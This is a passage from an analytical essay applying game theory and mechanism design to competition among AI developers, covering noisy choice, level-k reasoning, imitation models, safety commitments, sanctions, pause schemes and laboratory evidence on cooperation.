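People comparing the brightness of two lights make more mistakes when the lights are nearly equal. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) traces models of noisy choice back to experiments like this. In the usual "logit" version, a company holds back with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*kD*)), where *D* is how much more it expects to gain from holding back than from racing, and *k* is its precision. At a precision of zero, it is equally likely to choose either option. As precision rises, it chooses the better option more reliably, and mistakes that cause larger losses are always rarer than those that cause smaller ones. The noise can represent carelessness or things that outsiders can't see, such as an argument between departments.

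McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, turned this rule into an equilibrium by assuming that each player allows for the other's mistakes and knows how common they are. In the stag hunt, if each company holds back with probability *p*, then *D* is 3*p* − 2, and in equilibrium

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*k*(3*p* − 2))).

At a precision of 5, one solution has each company holding back about 99 per cent of the time, so cooperation survives with an occasional lapse. At a precision of 1, the only solution is about 20 per cent. Suppose A starts out certain that B will hold back. A then holds back with a probability of 73 per cent. But B is just as prone to error, so A should expect only 73 per cent from B, which lowers A's own chance to 55 per cent. B can reason the same way, so the chance falls to 41 per cent, then 32, and eventually settles at 20. Both companies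 would still rather hold back with a reliable partner, but they usually race because each expects the other to race, either by mistake or for fear of a mistake.

| Precision | Chance of racing by mistake when sure the rival will hold back | Chance of holding back in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 20% |
| 3 | 5% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 99%, or almost zero |

(At a precision of 5 there is also an unstable solution at 73 per cent. If each company puts the other's chance of holding back above that, expectations climb to 99 per cent, and if below, they collapse.)

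Cooperation collapses suddenly as noise increases. The good equilibrium disappears when precision falls below about 3.1, yet just above that point companies in it still hold back 88 per cent of the time. A company with this precision would race by mistake about 4 per cent of the time if it were certain that its rival would hold back. With six companies, when a single racer spoils the outcome for the rest, the good equilibrium requires this mistake rate to be below about 0.5 per cent. A precision of 5 is therefore enough for two companies but not for six. Higher stakes make mistakes rarer in this model, because multiplying all the payoffs by five has the same effect as multiplying the precision by five. However, higher stakes don't make it easier to work out what the payoffs are.

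Whether noise favours racing depends on the payoffs. *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence* (2005) follows the equilibrium as precision rises smoothly from zero, and proves that in games with two players and two options this path leads to the "risk-dominant" equilibrium. In a symmetric game like this one, that is the equilibrium in which both players make the choice that earns more on average against a rival that decides by coin toss. Holding back earns 2 against such a rival and racing earns 2.5, so the path leads to racing. If an agreement guaranteed 1.5 instead of 0 to a company that held back alone, perhaps through access to the racer's technology, and the other payoffs stayed the same, holding back would earn 2.75 against that rival. At a precision of 5, the racing equilibrium would then disappear and both companies would hold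 back 99 per cent of the time.

Without mistakes, the only equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is for both companies to defect, so mistakes can only increase cooperation. At a precision of 1, each company holds back about 13 per cent of the time.

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, showed that quantal response can fit any behaviour in any game if the modeller is free to choose the errors. Goeree and colleagues reply that the theory is testable under the usual assumption that errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. A company must then choose the better of two options more than half the time. In the stag hunt, this rules out any equilibrium in which both companies hold back with a probability between 50 and 67 per cent, because holding back would be the worse option and they would still choose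 it more often. Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, find conditions under which noise selects the same equilibrium whether or not it follows the logit formula. But nobody has estimated the precision of an AI developer, so a mistake rate of 4 per cent might be too high or too low.

A company's attitude to risk also affects whether it holds back. In the stag hunt, holding back is riskier than racing, because it pays either 4 or 0 while racing pays at least 2. A company that cares only about the average payoff holds back if it is at least 67 per cent sure that its rival will too. A company that values each payoff at its square root, so that extra gains count for progressively less, must be 84 per cent sure. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) studies populations whose members learn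 with noise. It finds that risk attitudes make no difference when the equilibrium that pays more also has the better worst case. In games like the stag hunt, where the equilibrium that pays more has the worse worst case, a large population settles on it if its members are risk-seeking enough. A developer's financial caution could therefore work against a safety agreement.

### Companies that think they are the thoughtful ones

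A company in a quantal response equilibrium makes mistakes but has accurate beliefs about its rival. Level-k models, which Dale Stahl, Paul Wilson and Rosemarie Nagel developed in the 1990s, drop the assumption of accurate beliefs. A level-0 player doesn't think about its rivals, and modellers usually assume it chooses at random. A level-1 player thinks everyone else is level 0 and chooses its best reply to them. A level-2 player thinks everyone else is level 1, and so on.

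In the stag hunt, a level-1 company expects its rival to hold back half the time. This is less than the two-thirds needed to make holding back worthwhile, so it races. A level-2 company expects its rival to race, so it races too, as does a company at any higher level. Each may consider itself careful and race because it thinks the rest of the industry is careless.

The result changes if level-0 companies instead keep a public promise to hold back 80 per cent of the time, out of habit. Level-1 companies then hold back, and so do all the levels above. The outcome depends on what developers expect from a rival that isn't thinking strategically, so a familiar routine, such as a pause for testing at the same point in every training run, might do more to encourage restraint than another argument about the common interest.

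In the cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published in 2004, each player assumes that the others are a mixture of all the levels below its own. They found that an average of about 1.5 steps of thinking fits many games. At that average, 22 per cent of companies are level 0. If the level-0 companies choose at random, everyone else races and only 11 per cent of all companies hold back. If they instead keep their promise 80 per cent of the time, everyone else holds back, and so do 96 per cent of companies overall.

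Shallow reasoning can also sustain an agreement that deeper reasoning would end. Suppose two companies in the prisoner's dilemma agree to hold back for exactly ten rounds. Fully rational companies would race in round ten, when nobody can punish them afterwards. Since both will race in round ten, they have nothing to lose by racing in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Now suppose that a level-0 company keeps the agreement unless its rival breaks it. A level-1 company keeps it for nine rounds and races in the tenth, a level-2 company races from the ninth, and a level-3 company from the eighth. Two level-2 companies therefore cooperate for eight rounds, then both race in the ninth because each expects the other to wait until the tenth.

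People tend to cooperate for longer than they would if they were fully rational. In the centipede game, two players take turns either to take the larger share of a growing prize or to pass it on. In equilibrium the first player takes it immediately, but fewer than 10 per cent did so in a laboratory test that Goeree and colleagues cite. A fixed end date may therefore do less damage to an agreement than equilibrium theory predicts until the date is close, when each company starts planning to leave just before its rival.

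### Companies that copy success

Evolutionary game theory assumes that companies do even less reasoning. They copy whoever is doing better, without having to work out what a rival will do. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) use it in *To regulate or not* to model a race for "AI supremacy" in some field. In the model, companies that skip safety precautions save time and money but risk a disaster that wipes out everything they have earned.

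In the main example, the race is 100 steps long and companies compete in pairs. A safe company completes one step per round and pays 1 for precautions. An unsafe company completes 1.5 steps and pays nothing. In each round, the two companies share a market worth 4 in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish gets a prize of 10,000, which they split if they finish together. Between races, a company compares its average earnings with those of another company, and the further behind it is, the more likely it is to switch to the other's strategy. Companies also occasionally try a strategy at random. Han and colleagues calculate how much of the time a population of 100 companies spends following each strategy.

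Suppose an unsafe company has a 60 per cent chance of disaster. Two safe companies each earn an average of 51 per round. An unsafe company facing a safe one earns 61, even after allowing for disasters, and leaves its rival with 0.6. Two unsafe companies earn 31 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and unsafe development spreads. The model's formulas give these results at other levels of danger:

| Chance of disaster for an unsafe company | The game between two companies | What spreads by imitation |
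|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Both earn more if both are unsafe | Unsafe development |
| 33–67% | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe development |
| 67–78% | Stag hunt | Unsafe development |
| Above 78% | Stag hunt, until disaster is almost certain | Safe development |

Han and colleagues call the range from 33 to 78 per cent the dilemma zone, because companies would earn more if all of them were safe but imitation leads them to be unsafe. If an unsafe company's speed is *s*, the zone runs from 1 − 1/*s* to 1 − 1/(3*s*). Its upper limit comes from the same test as in the noisy stag hunt. In a large population, the strategy that earns more against an even mixture of safe and unsafe companies spreads more easily.

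Safety therefore spreads unaided only when an unsafe company is very likely to ruin itself. Reducing the speed advantage of unsafe companies doesn't help much. Even if an unsafe company is only 10 per cent faster, its chance of ruin must exceed 70 per cent for safety to spread unaided, because the faster company takes the whole prize however narrowly it wins. When more than two companies compete in each race, safety doesn't spread unaided at any level of risk.

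Safe development does better when the race is so long that earnings along the way matter more than the prize. By the model's formulas, if the race lasts a million steps and an unsafe company's customers find out and refuse to buy from it in half of all rounds, safe development spreads at every level of danger. This happens even below 33 per cent, where the companies would all earn more by being unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races.

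That conclusion depends on whose losses count. The model measures social welfare by what developers earn. Han and colleagues check a version in which competitors share the damage from a disaster, but people outside the race never lose anything. With a 20 per cent chance of disaster, unsafe companies earn about 62 each in the shorter race, compared with 51 for safe ones, so precautions reduce welfare as the model measures it. They would be worthwhile if each disaster also caused outsiders losses of more than about 53, roughly what one safe company earns. The model may suit a technology whose failures mostly hurt its maker, but faster innovation would not justify a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe for everyone.

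### Punishments, promises and rewards

Safe companies might try to slow unsafe ones down, for example by reporting them to the authorities or refusing to work with them. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, study companies that slow themselves down to do this. If a sanction completely halts both companies, neither wins the prize, and when the prize is large enough, punishing companies do better than unsafe ones across the entire dilemma zone. A sanction that works well but slows the punishing company less can also suppress unsafe development at low levels of danger, where it is beneficial in the model.

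In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) model a way to avoid over-regulation by punishing only companies that break a promise. Before a race, two companies can agree to be safe, and the agreement takes effect only if both accept. The model has five kinds of company. Two kinds refuse to sign, one of which is openly unsafe while the other is safe anyway. The other three sign: one cheats, one keeps its promise but never punishes cheats, and one keeps its promise and punishes any partner that doesn't. The two kinds that keep their promise are safe with a partner that also signs and unsafe with one that refuses.

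With the same prize, speeds and costs as before, openly unsafe companies dominate when the danger is low. Companies that sign and punish dominate in the lower part of the dilemma zone. At higher levels of danger, most companies are safe without signing. The option to refuse therefore prevents over-regulation, as the model defines it, and the agreement makes safety more common where companies need it. The results are similar if an outside institution punishes instead.

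Much of the improvement in the dilemma zone comes from how signatories treat companies that refuse to sign. At a 60 per cent chance of disaster, an unsafe company earns 61 against a rival that is always safe but only 31 against a signatory, which responds to the refusal by being unsafe too. Two signatories earn 51 each, less any cost of making the agreement. A company therefore gains nothing by refusing, and no one has to punish it. But the signatory protects itself by abandoning precautions, so while refusers remain, the agreement can leave more companies taking risks. In a single race among six developers, one refusal might make the other five unsafe.

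Signatories still need to punish cheats, and how much punishing slows the punisher makes a big difference. In one version of the model, a sanction slows the cheat from 1.5 steps per round to 0.5 and the punisher from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher is now faster and wins. In another version, the cheat slows by the same amount but the punisher stops completely. The cheat still wins, and Han and colleagues find that some cheats survive. A developer that can punish only by giving up its own progress is in the same position as the second punisher.

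Rewards avoid the problem of over-regulation in several of the cases in the 2020 paper. A safe company can share knowledge or staff with another safe company, which speeds up the recipient and slows the giver. Suppose the recipient gains 1 step per round and the giver loses 0.3. Two companies that reward each other then move at 1.7 steps per round, faster than an unsafe company's 1.5. By the model's formulas, safety then spreads once the danger passes a little over 62 per cent, rather than 78 per cent, and no one is slowed down when the danger is low.

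However, companies that rewarded each other with faster progress would create the danger their pacing agreement was meant to avoid. In Han's models a safe company runs no risk at any speed, but in Fudenberg and Koh's the danger comes from capability getting ahead of safety. Money, customers or access to government contracts might be better rewards, provided the recipient didn't use them to race faster.

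### Unequal competitors, and competitors that look ahead

Real developers don't all compete equally with one another. In *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings* (2022), Theodor Cimpeanu, Han and colleagues put the race on networks in which a few companies have many connections and most have few. The conflict between individual and collective interests shrinks considerably, and the results suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry by concentrating on a minority of companies. A likely reason is that a well-connected company's earnings depend on whether its neighbours copy it. At a 60 per cent chance of disaster, an unsafe leader's earnings from each safe neighbour fall from 61 to 31 once the neighbour copies it, while a safe leader's earnings from each unsafe neighbour rise from 0.6 to 51. Being copied therefore makes a safe leader more successful,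 and so more likely to attract further imitators.

These models are hard to apply to frontier developers because those developers can look ahead, whereas an imitator doesn't consider that its rival will respond next year or that both would be better off with an agreement. The models also usually have 100 companies, while there are only a handful of frontier developers. With five companies, the same formulas put the danger above which safety is more likely to spread at 84 per cent instead of 78. With two, the danger has to exceed 99 per cent, because a company in these models copies any company that is ahead of it, and in a mixed pair the unsafe company is ahead unless disaster is almost certain. Two companies with any foresight would notice that they could earn 51 each instead of 31.

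Han and colleagues justify their simple model as a baseline for others to build on, since nobody can observe enough AI races to know how developers choose. They also include a basic strategic response, in which a company starts out safe and then copies its rival's previous move. In the short race, adding this company changes neither the outcome nor the conditions under which safety spreads. The thresholds also hold whether companies imitate weakly or strongly.

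This only partly answers the objection. The company that copies its rival responds one round late, when the rival is already half a step ahead. Both then move at the same speed, so the rival wins the entire prize. Retaliation is useless in this model because the race has a finish line and a tiny lead is enough to reach it first. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, there is no finish line and the rival responds at once, so retaliation works. Imitation probably describes how testing methods and release policies spread among dozens of developers better than it describes how three or four chief executives would decide whether to pace.

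The models may also overstate how well companies learn by imitation. Companies in the models compare average earnings, which include the cost of disasters, whereas real companies see what happened to particular rivals. If unsafe development leads to disaster 5 per cent of the time, 95 per cent of unsafe companies will look like successes worth copying. No company can learn from the first disaster if it ruins everybody.

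### Companies that underestimate the danger

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing example, firms can pace when the hazard is 0.7 but can only race when it is 0.4. Suppose the true hazard is 0.7 but both firms believe it is 0.4. No threat or promice can then sustain an agreement to pace, because each firm believes the agreement would leave it worse off. Both race, expecting a payoff of 0.417 each, but get only 0.370, when pacing would have given them 0.4.

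Under the conversion used earlier, these hazards correspond to annual chances of disaster of about 5 and 3 per cent. Evaluations can find particular dangerous capabilities, but it is hard to see how they could distinguish between two such small chances of something that has never happened. The firms lose less by overestimating the hazard than by underestimating it. If the hazard is 0.4 and they believe it is 0.7, they may pace and get a payoff of 0.4 instead of 0.417, a loss of 4 per cent. If they underestimate the hazard, they lose 7 per cent, not counting anyone else's losses.

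This can happen even if the industry is not overconfident on average. Suppose the hazard is 0.7 and each firm's estimate is correct on average, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 0.2. Each firm then has a 16 per cent chance of estimating the hazard at below 0.5 and refusing to pace. With two firms, the chance of at least one refusal is 29 per cent, and with six firms and the same cutoff, it would be about 65 per cent. If the six instead shared their evidence and all accepted the average of their estimates, the chance of a mistaken refusal would fall below 1 per cent. This is a strong reason to share safety information, but the calculation assumes that the firms' errors are independent. Averaging would not correct an error that all six made because they relied on the same flawed test.

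Optimism can also make firms stop too late. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* example, firms stop by the time the hazard reaches 0.5 if they can see each other's actions. If both perceived only four-sevenths of the true hazard, they could continue until it reached 0.875.

A developer might instead overestimate how fast safety is improving. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can see the safety line, but suppose two firms believe it is advancing at 0.8 when it is advancing at 0.5. With a hazard of 0.7 above the line, this mistake makes them more willing to pace, because they think they can develop quickly and stay safe. Both develop at 0.8 and soon move above the safety line. The agreement is worth about 0.345 to each firm, less than the 0.370 from open racing, because they face the same hazard and their profits grow more slowly. Neither firm has broken its promise, so an inspector who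 relied on the same estimate of safety would report that both were complying.

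## Agreement rules designed to survive mistakes and cheating

In mechanism design, a designer starts with a desired outcome, such as every developer holding back, and looks for rules under which the companies' own choices produce it. This reverses the approach taken so far, which was to fix the rules of each game and work out what companies would do under them. Economists have used mechanism design to create radio spectrum auctions and the system that matches American medical graduates to their first jobs, as Li (2024) describes in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*.

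In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, companies get 4 each if both hold back and 2 each if both race, while a lone racer gets 5 and its rival 0. Suppose each company hands a deposit to a third party and loses it if it races. With a deposit of more than 1, a company that expects its rival to hold back does best to hold back too, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. A designer who trusted both companies to calculate perfectly, and to expect the same of each other, could stop there. Less reliable companies need a larger deposit:

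| What a company assumes about its rival | The deposit must exceed |
|---|---|
| It will hold back | 1 |
| It is as likely to race as to hold back | 1.5 |
| It might do anything, so the company checks each case | 2 |
| It might do anything, and the company compares only its own best and worst outcomes | 5 |

In the third row, the difficult case is a rival that races. A developer then gets 0 from holding back and 2 minus the deposit from racing. If the deposit is above 2, holding back is best whatever the rival does. Economists call rules with this property strategy-proof.

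### Rules whose merit is easy to see

The last row comes from a stricter standard that Li (2017) proposed in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*. A strategy is obviously dominant if the worst result of keeping to it is at least as good as the best result of departing from it, judged at the first point where a player could depart. Holding back brings 0 at worst and racing brings 5 at best, so the deposit has to cover the whole difference. With that deposit, the company doesn't have to work out what happens in each case.

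Auctions show how much it matters that the best strategy is obvious. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, bidders always do best to bid what the object is worth to them. The same strategy is best when the price rises until one bidder is left, but there it is obvious, because bidders only have to check whether the current price is still below that value. In an experiment that Li describes, 76 per cent of the rising-price auctions ended at the price theory predicts, compared with no more than 20 per cent of the sealed-bid auctions, although the participants played 30 rounds.

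AI developers can hire economists to explain the rules, but they would rarely get 30 rounds of practice. They might also have good reason to distrust the designer's assurances. Google, for example, once wrongly told advertisers that its auction was strategy-proof. Li's earlier paper proves that an organiser can carry out an obviously strategy-proof rule by making each participant a separate promise that the participant can check for itself. This would suit developers who can't see how an evaluator treats their rivals.

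If the monitor can penalize an honest company by mistake and fail to catch a racer, no deposit is large enough to make holding back obviously best. A larger deposit makes the honest company's worst outcome worse, while a racer that escapes notice still gets 5. Simplicity also limits what a designer can achieve. Li shows that with three or more participants, no obviously strategy-proof rule reproduces a standard method of exchanging goods such as houses. *Are simple mechanisms optimal when agents are unsophisticated?* questions whether designers should prefer simple rules, since they can sometimes benefit from confusing participants. An auctioneer might use a confusing rule for that reason, but a developer would probably not sign a safety agreement it couldn't understand.

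### One unreliable company among several

A company may understand the rules and still fail to follow them. Eliaz (2002), in *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, borrows an idea from computer networks, which have to keep working when some processors break. He assumes that up to *k* players are faulty and may do anything, by mistake or out of malice, and that nobody knows which players they are. In a *k*-fault-tolerant equilibrium, every other player does best by following the rules, whoever the faulty players are and whatever they do. This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium when *k* is zero. If *k* equals the number of other players, following the rules has to be a player's best choice whatever the others do, as it is with a deposit above 2.

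Suppose five developers vote on whether a model has crossed an agreed danger level, all of them know the answer, and the majority decides. If one votes unpredictably and another considers lying, the three honest votes still win, so the liar would gain nothing. With four developers, the faulty one and the liar could tie the vote. Eliaz finds that a designer can make a wide class of rules work if there are at least three players and *k* is less than *n*/2 − 1, where *n* is the number of players. Five or six developers can therefore tolerate one faulty member, and seven can tolerate two. (His rules are more complicated than a vote because they also have to rule out equilibria in which everybody lies.)

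The condition is sufficient but not always necessary, so four developers might be enough under some rules. A flawed test that every developer uses is a greater worry, because it could make all the votes faulty at once.

Other companies fail more predictably, by underestimating how carefully their rivals think. De Clippel, Saran and Serrano (2019), in *Level-k Mechanism Design*, find that such companies may play a given game very differently from equilibrium players, but the designer can achieve much the same outcomes with either. Their 2014 paper, *Mechanism Design with Bounded Depth of Reasoning and Small Modeling Mistakes*, assumes that level-0 players tell the truth. If honesty is strictly better than lying when others are honest, level-1 players will also tell the truth, and so will players at each higher level, as happened with keeping a promise in the stag hunt.

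This chain can break when a developer does equally well by lying or telling the truth. In the vote above, a lie doesn't change the result, so a level-1 developer might lie, and a level-2 developer has to allow for that. A small payment for each vote that a later investigation confirms would make honesty strictly better. Such strict incentives also help if the designer has slightly misjudged the players. *Continuous Level-k Mechanism Design* (de Clippel and colleagues, 2021) finds that protecting against small modelling mistakes adds almost no requirements with limited reasoners but very demanding ones with equilibrium players. *Mechanism design with level-k types* (Kneeland, 2017) finds that the equivalence isn't complete. Limited reasoning makes the designer's task harder in some settings and easier in others, such as a sale between one buyer and one seller.

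### Joining only if the others join

A company also has to decide whether to sign. In an assurance contract, a promise takes effect only if enough others make it too, as on crowdfunding sites that return pledges when a project misses its target. Two companies in the prisoner's dilemma could sign an enforceable contract to hold back that binds neither unless both sign. A company that signs gets 4 if its rival also signs and 2 if it doesn't, because both then race. A company that refuses always gets 2. The worst result of signing equals the best result of refusing, so signing is obviously dominant, and a company can sign without trusting its rival.

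According to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. But if every developer says this, each can wait for the others to start, a problem that a contract with a starting date removes.

With more companies, some may prefer to stay out. The economist Scott Barrett has studied this problem in environmental treaties since the 1990s, and Gan cites his argument that treaties work when their terms make joining and complying worthwhile for each party. In a simple example in the spirit of his models, each of six companies can hold back at a cost of 5 to itself, and the added safety is worth 2 to each of the six. If all six hold back, each gets 12 − 5, or 7. But only three will, and they get 1 each. If one of them left, the other two would lose money by holding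 back, so they would stop too and all three would get 0. A fourth company would get 3 by joining but 6 by staying out, so none joins.

If a clause requires all six companies to sign before the agreement binds anyone, a company gets 7 when it signs with the others and 0 when it refuses. But after a refusal, the other five would still gain 5 each by going ahead without that company, so they will be tempted to lower the threshold. A company that foresees this will refuse and get 10. The clause therefore works only if the parties can't easily amend it.

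A unanimity rule is also vulnerable to accidents. If each company has a 10 per cent chance of failing to sign for some unrelated reason, such as a board dispute, all six sign only 53 per cent of the time. With a threshold of five, the agreement starts 89 per cent of the time, but each company has a reason to hope it will be the one left out. A fixed second signing date might be a better remedy, because it gives a company that failed by accident another chance without excusing one that refuses deliberately.

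### After the first missed deadline

Graduated sanctions start small and increase when breaches are serious or repeated. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found them in many long-lasting arrangements for sharing pastures, fisheries and irrigation water. *Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) proposes a consortium of AI developers with sanctions that range from warnings to exclusion and start automatically within 72 hours of verified non-compliance. An excluded member would lose access to the other members' models. This would punish cheating without starting a race, but sharing the models in the first place would help weaker members catch up, which is odd for an agreement meant to slow development.

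A lenient first step can still deter cheating if that step is an investigation. Suppose a company gains 1 by racing secretly for a quarter. As before, a racer misses its evaluation deadline nine times in ten and an honest company once in ten. If every missed deadline brings a fine, the fine has to be 1.25 to deter racing, and an honest company pays 0.125 a quarter on average. Now suppose a missed deadline leads to an inspection, and the company is fined only if the inspection finds a breach. If inspections detect 90 per cent of real breaches and wrongly accuse 5 per cent of honest companies, a fine of about 1.24 is enough, and the honest company's average payment falls to about 0.006.

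Inspection takes time, though. If a racer continues for another quarter while the inspectors work, it gains 2 and the fine has to double. In the faster version of Fudenberg and Koh's pacing example, the longest tolerable delay at a hazard of 0.7 was less than four months, and a month-long inquiry would use up more than a quarter of that. To avoid this problem, an agreement could freeze a suspect training run, which is reversible, within Young's 72 hours, and leave irreversible measures, such as confiscating a deposit or releasing the other companies from their promises, until an arbitrator has ruled.

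### Review dates when computing power grows

An inspection rule that works at the start of a pause can fail later. In Gan's model, the follower initially needs 12 months to catch up, so a rule that inspectors must find any breach within a year seems adequate. A year into the pause, growing computing power has cut the catch-up time to 8.6 months. Inspectors who then find a breach in its tenth month have followed the rule, but the follower has already overtaken the leader.

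A review date lets the parties tighten the rule. By Gan's figures, they need about 40 per cent more monitoring after a year than at the start, and nearly 70 per cent more after 18 months. The date when monitoring stops being worth its cost moves a long way when one assumption changes:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement is worth its cost |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| A country needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
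| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

The third change, greater similarity between the rivals, may matter most in practice. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months. No agreement can then start at the original cost of monitoring, though one can at half that cost. Gan models states, and his follower does only as much research of its own as 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power would allow. Frontier companies are probably much more evenly matched, so low-cost monitoring may matter even more to them.

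A fixed end to the pause discourages late cheating in Gan's model, because a secret programme takes months to pay off and a country that starts one shortly before the scheduled restart can't overtake in time. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a known last round tempted companies to cheat early. Gan's result seems to favour short, renewable pauses, although a secret programme could continue through a renewal. Inspectors would therefore have to look hardest just before each renewal, while the parties can still let the pause lapse. Gan's model has no repeated renewals and no false findings, so it gives no basis for deciding how often the reviews should come.

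### Floors that lower safety and floors that raise it

The parties might ask a government to set a minimum safety standard for all of them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that such a standard can reduce safety if it applies to the wrong company. The paper models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it, for example for hospitals. The developer first raises safety from zero, and the specialist can then raise it further. Each company's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds. Revenue equals the final level of safety, and in this example the two companies split it equally.

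Without regulation, the developer and the specialist each add 0.25, so safety reaches 0.5 and each earns 0.1875. Now a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, slightly below its current level. The developer stops spending on safety, because the specialist has to reach 0.49 anyway. Safety falls to 0.49, the developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the specialist's falls to about 0.005. With these numbers, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and a floor of 0.38 lowers it by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the model, for any revenue split that gives both a share, some floor on the specialist alone lowers safety.

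Now suppose the regulator requires the developer to reach 0.5 and the specialist to reach 1. Safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than it did without regulation. The companies need these floors to commit them to the arrangement. If they relied on a simple promise, the specialist would stop at 0.75 once the developer had reached 0.5, earning 0.3125 and leaving the developer with 0.125.

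These two companies are a supplier and its customer, and safety earns them money, so the result doesn't apply directly to rival laboratories. But the backfiring has the same cause as in Gordon and colleagues' model, where companies that shared security information cut their own spending when someone else's work protected them. A safety agreement could lead to the same response if it tested only released products and set no standard for the internal models that companies build them from.

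### A pause that a failed test sets off

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) combines many of these clauses in one scheme. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it. Other developers are told of the failure and stop work on similar models, and all the developers stop publishing related research. The failed model's developer then contains it, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards. Work resumes only when the models meet a safety threshold, which Alaga and Schuett suggest setting higher than the one that triggered the pause.

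One proposal for such agreements has four versions. In the first, developers promise nothing and respond to public pressure. In the second, they sign a contract with financial penalties and an independent arbitrator. In the third, they all give one auditor the power to test their models and to start and end a pause. In the fourth, the law requires all this and a regulator enforces it. In an example of the second version, five developers sign the contract and a sixth does not.

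Suppose first that a safe model fails a test by mistake. Five companies stop work, and the stricter test for resuming makes the error slow to correct. If a safe model has a 95 per cent chance of passing each test and has to pass three more to resume, about 14 per cent of mistaken pauses will continue after the first attempt to end them. After a few such episodes, people may ignore a real warning, which Alaga and Schuett compare to the boy who cried wolf. A leading company might even fail a test on purpose to hold its rivals back.

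Requiring more than one auditor to confirm a failure makes mistakes and tricks harder, but some confirmation rules miss real danger. Suppose each auditor wrongly fails 5 per cent of safe models and wrongly passes 10 per cent of dangerous ones, and that their errors are independent:

| What starts the pause | Safe models that start it | Dangerous models that don't |
|---|---|---|
| One auditor's finding | 5% | 10% |
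| A finding by any of three auditors | 14% | 0.1% |
| A finding by two of three auditors | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| A finding by all three auditors | 0.01% | 27% |

Requiring two out of three auditors to agree does better than relying on a single auditor on both counts. But it also triples the number of outsiders with access to the model, and Alaga and Schuett warn that auditors may be easier to steal from than developers. As a compromise, the developer whose model failed could stop at once, while the others would stop only if a second auditor agreed.

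Now suppose a dangerous model really does fail, but its developer misses the deadline for telling the others, who keep training similar models in the meantime. The contract should punish the delay, but not so much that the developer would rather hide the failure. Say the developer loses 3 if it reports on time and has to pause, and 10 if it hides the failure and the truth comes out, which happens half the time. It loses 5 on average by hiding, so a sensible developer reports on time. Once it is late, however, a penalty of more than 2 makes hiding the better choice. A flat penalty of 4 for any breach of the reporting rule would give every company that missed the deadline by a day a reason to stay silent. If better protection for whistleblowers raised the chance of discovery to 80 per cent, the late penalty could be as high as 5. The common auditor in the third version avoids the problem, since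 it already knows when the model failed.

The sixth company creates a harder problem. If the five announce why they have stopped, the sixth learns that the capability is within reach, but if they stay silent, it may unknowingly build the same dangerous model. The five could send it the test and the safeguards while keeping the training method secret. If it carries on anyway, they must either fall behind or restart just after one of them has found something dangerous. The contract could let them resume only up to the sixth company's level, with the new safeguards in place, though they would need some way to measure that level. *Response to Coordinated pausing* makes a related point, that developers who fear falling behind will want a clear case for accepting the disadvantages of a pause.

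Alaga and Schuett want the threshold for a pause to be very high, so that pauses are rare. Rare pauses make the scheme easier to sign and limit the damage from false alarms, but they also let capability grow at full speed in between. The scheme therefore restricts developers much less than pacing does. A signatory might still break the contract and pay the penalty, since courts in many countries seldom force a company to do what it promised. Larger penalties linked to revenue would help. But Felstead points out that the more binding the contract becomes, the more it resembles an illegal agreement between competitors to restrict output.

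A law would bind the sixth company and remove most of the antitrust problem. Alaga and Schuett favour the common auditor for now and a legal requirement eventually. They also expect companies to lobby for weak requirements, and a regulator might come under pressure not to enforce them. The penalty for continuing to race during a pause would then depend on officials who had their own reasons not to impose it, and a developer would have to guess how they would act, as it now does with its rivals.

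## Laboratory experiments and role-play exercises

Equilibrium theory often allows both racing and holding back. Since the 1970s, researchers have paid people to play games of this kind and recorded their choices.

### Cooperation that could have worked

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, two companies can sustain cooperation if each values the next period at least a third as much as the present one. Laboratory experiments reproduce this discounting by making the length of the game random. After two people play a round, the computer ends the game with a fixed probability. A 90 per cent chance of another round has the same effect as valuing the next round at 90 per cent of this one. When the game ends, each player gets a new partner and starts again.

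*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016; final version 2018) pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 participants and 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probabilities. By the seventh game, 14 per cent of people began by cooperating when cooperation couldn't be an equilibrium, and 49 per cent did when it could. The difference is in the direction theory predicts, but about half the players defected from the start even when cooperation could be an equilibrium.

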